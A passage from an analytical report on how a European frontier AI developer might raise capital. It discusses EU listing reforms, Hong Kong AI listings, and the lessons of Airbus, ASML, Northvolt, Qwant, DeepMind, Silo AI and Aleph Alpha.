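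Englesson argues that a US listing moves a company's centre of gravity, "often permanently". That may be true of companies that expect most of their growth in America. But Spotify still has its main offices in Stockholm eight years after listing, and Arm remains in Cambridge.

### What the EU is changing

The Listing Act, a package of EU laws from 2024, makes it cheaper and easier to join a European exchange. According to Linklaters' *EU Listing Act*, a company must publish its prospectus, the document that describes the business and the offer, only three working days before the end of a first share sale instead of six. The share of the company that the public must own falls from 25% to 10%. For a company worth €21 billion, like Mistral, that lowers the required public holding from €5.25 billion to €2.1 billion.

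The most useful change for a developer may be that a listed company can now increase its number of shares by up to 30% within 12 months without a full prospectus. A company the size of Mistral could raise about €6 billion a year this way, twice what Mistral raised in its September round, if its shareholders agreed and enough investors wanted to buy.

The EU Listing Act package took effect in stages between December 2024 and December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *The EU Listing Act* (2026) reported in June that some of the detailed rules and national laws were late, so companies had to use drafts as guidance.

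One part of the package, a new directive on multiple-vote shares, is of limited help to large companies. It requires every member state to allow these shares, with national laws due by 5 December 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2024/2810* (2024)), but only for companies on multilateral trading facilities, which are mostly lighter-regulated markets for smaller companies. It doesn't apply to companies on the main regulated markets (Loyens & Loeff's *The Listing Act*), where a developer worth €20 billion would list. Member states must also protect other shareholders, for example by capping votes per share (European Parliament's *Multiple-vote share structures*). The directive changes little in countries that already allow such shares. Kuha, Termonen and Åkerlund, in *The EU Listing Act*, expect no significant effect in Finland.

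The Commission has also proposed an optional EU-wide company form called EU Inc., also known as the "28th regime" because it would exist alongside the 27 national systems. Under the March 2026 proposal, founders could register a company online within 48 hours for less than €100, and the company could offer one share-option plan to staff across the EU. The Commission asked the European Parliament and national governments to agree on the law by the end of 2026. The law would remove some reasons to incorporate in the US, especially for young companies that want investors from several countries, but it would not deepen Europe's stock markets.

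The Scaleup Europe Fund's preference for European exits is meant to more directly keep listings in Europe. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU commissioner for start-ups, said that Europe's quantum-computing companies need a way to grow and list without leaving for New York (EQT's *The challenge of creating Europe’s first trillion-euro company*). If the fund had a €300 million stake and the smaller premium of 16.5% were real, insisting on a purely European listing would cost it about €50 million. Listing in both Europe and the United States could avoid much of that cost, though legal and accounting bills would be higher, and the fund could reasonably count it as a European exit.

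### Two developers that listed in Hong Kong

MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, while both were losing far more than they earned in revenue. Z.ai raised about $558 million at HK$116.20 a share, and its shares rose 13% on the first day. MiniMax raised about $619 million at HK$165 a share, and its shares closed the first day at HK$345. At that price, MiniMax could have raised the same amount by selling less than half as many shares.

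A loss-making model developer can sell shares on an exchange outside the US, and investors may even be eager to buy them. Hong Kong prepared for such listings in 2023 by changing its rules to admit specialist technology companies with little or no revenue. Before MiniMax's public offering opened there, large investors, including Alibaba and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, had also committed to buy shares. A European exchange could adopt similar rules, and ASML or Samsung could commit to buy shares in a developer listing there, as Alibaba did.

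But Hong Kong faced less competition for these companies' listings than Paris would for Mistral's. The US government had put Z.ai on a trade blacklist a year earlier, which made a New York listing practically impossible. Hong Kong also has investors from mainland China and abroad on one exchange, whereas the EU's investors are spread across many exchanges.

The two companies also raised only about $1.18 billion together, or €1 billion at $1.16 to the euro. That is a third of what Mistral raised privately in September, and less than 5% of what leading Chinese developers raised in the first eight months of 2026. MiniMax's portion would pay for about 13 months of research at its early 2026 rate of spending. A home exchange can therefore help finance a low-cost developer that follows the frontier, but the company will soon have to sell shares again, at whatever price investors then offer.

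## What earlier European champions and comparable firms show

Stock-market investors came late to Europe's best-known industrial successes. Airbus had developed aircraft with government loans for three decades before its parent company listed in 2000, and ASML spent eleven years under private owners before it listed in 1995. This section compares them with the bankrupt battery maker Northvolt, Europe's attempts to build a search engine, and three AI companies that started well: DeepMind, Silo AI and Aleph Alpha. For each, it covers how much capital was needed, who supplied it, which customers were sure to buy and how it turned out.

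### Airbus and loans repaid from sales

French and German companies founded Airbus in 1970, with their governments' backing, to compete with Boeing and other American airliner makers. Spanish and British companies joined later. Governments covered nearly all the cost of developing its first aircraft, the A300, through launch aid, a loan that the company repays from its sales.

For example, a government might lend €1 billion to develop an aircraft and collect €3 million on each of the first 500 sold. If Airbus sells all 500, the government gets €1.5 billion. If it sells only 200, the government gets €600 million and loses €400 million of its loan. Launch aid therefore exposes taxpayers to much the same risk as buying shares, but it doesn't dilute the owners' stakes.

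Gellman Research Associates estimated in a 1990 study for the US Commerce Department that governments had committed $13.5 billion in support to Airbus. The department had an interest in a high figure because it was in a trade dispute with Europe, but the total certainly ran into billions.

Airbus's first customers were Air France and Lufthansa, both state-owned at the time, but their orders were small. For about a year and a half from the end of 1975, Airbus sold almost nothing, and finished aircraft stood unsold in Toulouse. That ended when the American carrier Eastern Air Lines tried out four A300s for six months in 1977, almost free of charge, and ordered 23 the following year. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding, and governments kept lending for new models throughout that time.

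Taxpayers did well on some Airbus aircraft and badly on others. Britain lent £250 million for the A320 in 1984 and got it back with a profit. Germany lent €942 million for the much larger A380, and Airbus had repaid only about a third of that when it announced the end of the programme in 2019. Damien Neven and Paul Seabright, in *European Industrial Policy* (1995), simulated the aircraft market with and without Airbus. They estimated that Europe would probably earn a reasonable return overall, largely by taking profits from American manufacturers. The US objected to the launch aid, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed it to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. A year later, the organization allowed the EU to retaliate for American support to Boeing.

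Launch aid works for aircraft because they sell for so long. The A320 entered service in 1988, and Airbus still sells an updated version. A levy on sales of an AI model would bring in money for about a year before a better model replaced it. A government could ask for a share of the developer's total revenue instead, but its return would depend on the company surviving, much as a shareholder's does.

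### ASML and customers who paid for research

The electronics group Philips and a smaller Dutch company, ASM International, set up ASML in 1984 to make machines that print patterns on chips. According to Holland High Tech's *Without this predecessor of the National Growth Fund* (2024), each parent invested 7.5 million guilders, and a state credit scheme for new technology added 25 million guilders (€11.3 million), more than 60% of the starting capital. Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, said in 2024 that the company would not have existed without the state's money.

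*ASML's founding story*, by the company's own historian (van Duijn, 2024), makes the state's money look less decisive. It reports that the engineers needed about 120 million guilders to upgrade, produce and sell their machine, three times what the company started with. ASM's founder, Arthur del Prado, was already preparing to sell more shares on Nasdaq, so he had another source of funds. The Ministry of Economic Affairs may have helped more by bringing ASM and Philips together. Philips thought ASM too junior and wanted an American partner, Perkin-Elmer, but the ministry argued for ASM. Philips agreed to work with ASM only after the talks with Perkin-Elmer had failed.

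The engineers knew early on that they couldn't afford to build the machine for Philips alone and would have to sell it to other chipmakers too. ASML still lost money for years. ASM pulled out in 1988 because it could no longer bear the losses, and Philips kept the company alive until it could go public. ASML received modest public funding at the start, but it survived because a large industrial owner was willing to wait.

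By 2012 ASML was the market leader and needed money to speed up two very expensive projects: extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns, and equipment for larger silicon discs, or wafers. Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised to pay €1.38 billion towards the research between 2013 and 2017 (ASML, 2012). That was an average of €276 million a year, equal to nearly half of ASML's research and development spending in 2012.

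The three customers also bought 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion, but ASML passed all of that on to its other shareholders. Only about a quarter of the combined €5.2 billion was new money for development. The customers' shares carried votes only in exceptional circumstances, according to ASML (2012), so the company got the research money without giving up control.

The chip industry later shelved the larger wafers. EUV worked, though chipmakers didn't use it in mass production until about 2019, and ASML is still the only company that makes the machines. ASML's customers had good reason to pay for the research because no other supplier was close to building what they needed. ASML and Samsung now own shares in Mistral, but Mistral's customers can already buy better models from several other companies, so they have much less reason to pay for its research.

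### Northvolt and orders that depended on delivery

Two former Tesla executives founded Northvolt in 2016 to make battery cells for Europe's carmakers. World Auto Forum's *Europe’s would-be battery champion Northvolt files for bankruptcy* puts the amount Northvolt raised at more than $10 billion, including public financing. Pratty (2024), in *VW, Goldman and pension funds*, gives $13 billion in debt and equity, and Chemistry World's *Northvolt bankruptcy dents European battery industry ambitions* gives more than $15 billion. The higher totals may include loans that Northvolt never drew. Volkswagen owned 21% of the company and Goldman Sachs 19%. The European Investment Bank lent it money, and the German federal government and the state of Schleswig-Holstein backed a €600 million convertible loan for a factory in the state.

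Northvolt had $55 billion of orders by 2022, according to Today in the Markets. But carmakers pay for batteries on delivery, and Northvolt delivered few. Its factory in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, struggled to make more than one gigawatt-hour of batteries, although the company had planned for 16, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt’s bankruptcy mean for Europe’s battery ambitions?*.

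Such low output made each battery far too expensive to produce. If the factory's fixed costs were €500 million a year, they would come to €31 per kilowatt-hour at an annual output of 16 gigawatt-hours and €500 at an output of one. The average price of a finished battery pack in 2024 was $115 per kilowatt-hour, according to the research firm BloombergNEF.

BMW cancelled an order with Northvolt worth about $2 billion in June 2024. An observer quoted by Fortune (2025) blames Northvolt for expanding to new places before it had its first factory under control. When Northvolt filed for bankruptcy protection in the US in November 2024, it had $30 million in cash, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and owed $5.8 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025, and in August the American company Lyten agreed to buy most of what was left.

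Fortune (2025) reported that Northvolt blamed rising capital costs, disrupted supply chains and changes in demand. Those problems were real, but they also affected battery makers that survived, and Northvolt was responsible for its own production failures.

Volkswagen, Goldman Sachs and BMW invested their own money in Northvolt, with their own engineers to advise them. Its failure therefore counts against growth investors almost as much as against governments that pick winners, though critics of industrial policy treat it as a warning about governments. Northvolt also shows the risk of long-term contracts, because it delivered late. Mistral could do the same, since it has sold computing capacity that it has yet to build, but it buys finished chips from Nvidia and doesn't have to learn how to make them.

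### Quaero and Qwant

In 2005 President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced Quaero, a Franco-German project that politicians presented as an answer to Google. The French partners wanted to search images, sound and video, but the Germans were more interested in text and left at the end of 2006 to start their own programme, Theseus. In March 2008 the European Commission approved €99 million of French aid for Quaero, which had a budget of about €200 million.

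In the three years between the announcement and the approval, Google's annual spending on research and development rose from about $600 million to $2.8 billion. The five years of French aid would have covered less than three weeks of Google's research spending in 2008. Quaero ended in 2013. It paid for useful research on speech and image recognition but never produced a search engine that the public used. It had no customers to satisfy, because its member companies and institutes received grants for doing research.

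Qwant, a French search engine, opened to the public in 2013 and attracted users, but its share of the French market stayed very small despite public support. The European Investment Bank lent it €25 million, and in 2017 Caisse des Dépôts supplied most of an €18.5 million round alongside the German publisher Axel Springer. In 2020 the French state made Qwant the default search engine on civil servants' computers. Qwant kept losing money and relied on Microsoft's Bing for many of its results and advertisements. It was close to failure in 2023 when the founder of the French cloud company OVHcloud took control through a new company, with Caisse des Dépôts as a minority shareholder. Qwant and Ecosia, a German search engine, have since begun building their own European search index.

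The state's backing brought users to Qwant who hadn't chosen it, and they generated little revenue because a search engine makes its money from advertisers. A government preference for buying European AI models would help developers more, since ministries pay for the models they use. But Qwant's dependence on Bing should worry a government that wants a sovereign supplier, because Qwant had a European owner and brand while an American company did much of the technical work.

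### DeepMind and Silo AI sold early

DeepMind had no product on the market when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in London in 2010. Their investors included Elon Musk and Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's American venture firm. In 2015 Hassabis told Wired that it would have taken him many years to build a business with Google's resources, and that he would rather spend the time solving intelligence. In later interviews he also cited Google's computing power and freedom from constant fundraising as reasons for the sale.

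DeepMind relied heavily on its parent's computing power and money. In 2017 its program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself on 5,000 of Google's own AI chips. Few European companies could have rented anything comparable at the time. According to its published accounts, DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion between 2017 and 2019, three times its purchase price, and its parent covered the losses. It made its first profit in 2020, when almost all its revenue came from other parts of the same group.

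To keep DeepMind independent, a European investor would therefore have needed far more than £400 million. By the end of the decade, it would have had to put in that sum again every year, for a company with almost no outside customers. A fund that must show returns within ten years could hardly have done this. A government could have, but in 2014 few officials would have recognised that the company was worth the money.

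Silo AI of Helsinki, by contrast, grew mostly on consulting income from industrial customers. It trained open language models for Finnish and other European languages on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland with AMD chips. The largest version of its first model, Poro, took about 2 × 10²³ operations to train, a fiftieth of the compute in a 10²⁵-operation run. In July 2024 AMD agreed to buy the company for about $665 million. AMD wanted engineers who knew how to train models on its chips, and many of Silo's had learned on LUMI, which European taxpayers had paid for.

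Silo AI had no realistic chance of reaching the frontier on a public supercomputer that it had to share with climate scientists. Its sale is evidence that public computing time can create valuable skills in Europe without keeping the company under European ownership.

### Aleph Alpha, from national hope to merger partner

Aleph Alpha was the closest Germany came to having an AI champion. The Heidelberg company released a language model in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and ministers were soon appearing with its founder, Jonas Andrulis. In November 2023 the company announced it had raised more than $500 million from investors led by Bosch Ventures, an AI business park in Heilbronn and the companies of the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl (Aleph Alpha, 2023).

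Only about a quarter of that, €110 million, was equity. Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*, found that €300 million was a research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, spread over ten years. The rest was revenue guarantees from the investors. If the foundation paid out the grant evenly, Aleph Alpha got €30 million a year. At the prices in Denain and Wu's example, that would pay for about one and a half training runs of 10²⁵ operations, with nothing left for other costs. A month later Mistral raised €385 million in its Series A, three and a half times as much equity.

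Aleph Alpha had turned down an offer from Intel. Andrulis told Bergen that he preferred a deal that didn't require buying computing resources from an investor. He concentrated on German companies and public bodies, although some colleagues wanted to expand abroad. By 2024, the company made 90–95% of its sales in Germany. Its 2023 sales were just under €1 million, against a forecast of €5.9 million.

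In August 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing with the best general models and switched to software that helps customers use any developer's models. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis said. He blamed the cost of computing and the growing power of a few companies. People close to the company also blamed slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion. Even the government of its home state, Baden-Württemberg, ran part of its Aleph Alpha system on a model from Mistral.

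The company still trains models, but with narrower aims. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, an open-weight model designed for public administration and industry, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports. According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), other open-weight reasoning models perform better, and the model's main attractions are its command of German and its compliance with European law.

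By then Aleph Alpha had agreed to join Cohere, the Canadian developer. The two announced their plan in April 2026 and signed a binding agreement on 16 September. They call it a merger, but BÖRSE ONLINE describes it as effectively a takeover by Cohere. Cohere will keep its name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Regulators still had to approve the deal, which the companies expected to close by the end of the year (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

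The German company Schwarz is leading Cohere's current funding round and has committed $600 million, more than the total funding Aleph Alpha announced in 2023. Cohere aims to raise up to C$7 billion, or about $5 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The Canadian government will invest up to $1.14 billion of that round (Dina, 2026, *'Frontier fatalism'*). Cohere plans to keep a headquarters in Canada and to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030.

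Canada is doing what some Europeans want to do for Mistral. It could provide as much as 23% of the round, enough to ask for something in return, whereas the European Commission probably provided about 2% of Mistral's September round. But the merged company would be an odd European champion. If the EU adopted Mistral's proposed preference for suppliers under European control, Cohere might not qualify, despite its German staff and its largest German backer.

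### What separates the successes from the failures

| Company | Capital | Main suppliers of capital | Assured customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | $13.5 billion of public support by 1989, on an American estimate | Governments | Air France and Lufthansa, with small orders | Overtook Boeing in 2003 |
| ASML | 40 million guilders at the start, €1.38 billion from customers for 2013–2017 | Philips, ASM, the Dutch state, then chipmakers | Intel, TSMC and Samsung for EUV | Only maker of EUV machines |
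| Northvolt | $10–15 billion | Carmakers, funds, banks and public lenders | $55 billion of orders, payable on delivery | Bankrupt in 2025 |
| Quaero | About €200 million | France and the participating companies | None | Ended in 2013 with no popular search engine |
| Qwant | Tens of millions of euros | Public lenders and investors, Axel Springer | Civil servants, by default | Rescued by a new owner in 2023 |
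| DeepMind | £1.25 billion of losses in 2017–2019 | American investors, then Google | Google, after the sale | American-owned since 2014 |
| Silo AI | Little outside capital | Its own consulting income | None, but steady industrial clients | AMD bought it in 2024 |
| Aleph Alpha | More than $500 million announced, a quarter of it equity | Schwarz, Bosch and others | Investors' revenue guarantees | Agreed to join Cohere in 2026 |

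Committed customers helped most when they needed a product that nobody else could supply, as Intel, TSMC and Samsung needed ASML's EUV machines. BMW could buy batteries from Asian makers, and it dropped Northvolt when deliveries were late. Demand for frontier AI is huge, but few customers depend on a single supplier as ASML's do. A bank can usually switch to another model, so its contract will support a European developer only while that developer's model is good enough. Defence ministries that refuse to depend on American suppliers come closer to being committed, but their AI budgets are much smaller than the chipmakers' budgets.

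All the successful companies had an owner or lender that could bear losses for a decade or more: Philips for ASML, governments for Airbus and Google for DeepMind. None of these backers depended on quick returns from the company it supported. Aleph Alpha's foundation grant was long-term enough, but too small. Long-term funding also doesn't help a company that can't make its product. Northvolt had that problem and would probably have lost another billion if it had received it.

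Competition seems to have helped Airbus and ASML. Airbus had to persuade an American airline to buy its planes because its home market was too small, and ASML had to beat Japanese rivals in a world market. Aleph Alpha relied on German customers and Qwant on French ministries, and neither had to build the best product to keep them. This pattern fits what Aghion and co-authors found in Chinese manufacturing, though a handful of companies is too few to prove it. Mistral has the same advantage for now because it competes with American and Chinese rivals.

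Airbus and ASML also had stable goals. Airlines wanted much the same from an aircraft in 1990 as in 1970: safety, low fuel consumption and enough seats. ASML worked toward one wavelength of light for about two decades. Frontier AI is stable only in the sense that more compute has kept producing better models. The methods change much faster. OpenAI's o1, for example, made long reasoning standard within months. A developer can find that its last model was built for tests that no longer matter.

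The older cases are least useful as a guide to costs. ASML's research and development spending grew from €589 million in 2012 to €4.3 billion in 2024, or about 18% a year. OpenAI's compute spending triples every year, so it grows by the same factor in under two years. A fixed annual budget that covered the whole cost of keeping up at the start would cover 72% of it two years later if costs grew at ASML's rate, but only 11% at OpenAI's. Airbus could survive a year and a half with hardly any sales and then carry on from roughly where it was, but a frontier developer that lost a year and a half of income would have to spend five times as much as before to match OpenAI.

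AI developers show results quickly, which works in Europe's favour. Northvolt took five years to produce its first battery cell, and investors in EUV lithography had to wait far longer, but Mistral released its first model within months of its seed round. Governments and funds that back an AI developer can assess its models several times a year, so they could pay in stages and stop if it fell too far behind.

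### How far eight famous companies can be trusted

People remember the champions that became world leaders and those that wasted a fortune. If governments backed 40 companies, of which four became world leaders, six collapsed after wasting a fortune and 30 slowly declined, the success rate would be 10%, but a reader of a book about the ten famous ones would see a rate of 40%.

The governments behind Airbus also built Concorde, but only Air France and British Airways flew its 14 production aircraft in regular service. France set up a computer maker, CII, in 1966 to rival IBM, and ten years later merged it into a joint company with the American firm Honeywell. In 1984, when ASML was founded with 50 engineers and an outdated machine, the Dutch and West German governments began to support a much larger "Mega-project", in which Philips and Siemens developed memory chips. *A new innovation strategy,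 1984-1988* describes the aid of those years as a deliberate attempt to halt Europe's decline in microelectronics. A Dutch official at the time would probably have chosen to back memory chips rather than ASML. Philips gave up its part of the project in 1990, and the successor to Siemens's memory business became insolvent in 2009.

The table has so few cases that removing any one of them can change the lesson. Airbus is the only company in it that became a world leader mainly on public money. Without Airbus, the best remaining success would be ASML, which suggests a much cheaper approach of giving a small credit at the start and then relying on private owners and paying customers. Supporters of a European AI champion who want decades of large public spending are therefore relying heavily on the example of Airbus.

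Northvolt had more than $10 billion and a full order book, and it still failed. Every other failure in the table had little money, so without Northvolt the cases would seem to show that Europe loses because it spends too little.

The case for industrial customers as investors looks weak without the example of ASML. Volkswagen and BMW both owned shares in Northvolt and ordered its batteries, and Bosch and Schwarz were also investors in Aleph Alpha and customers of it, on a smaller scale. In each case, the investors' orders made the company look stronger than it was.

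DeepMind is the only company in the table that reached the AI frontier, and it did so with an American parent's money and chips. The other AI cases are a consultancy that was sold to a chipmaker and a developer that stopped trying to reach the frontier. Neither ever had a tenth as much equity funding as Mistral raised in September 2026.
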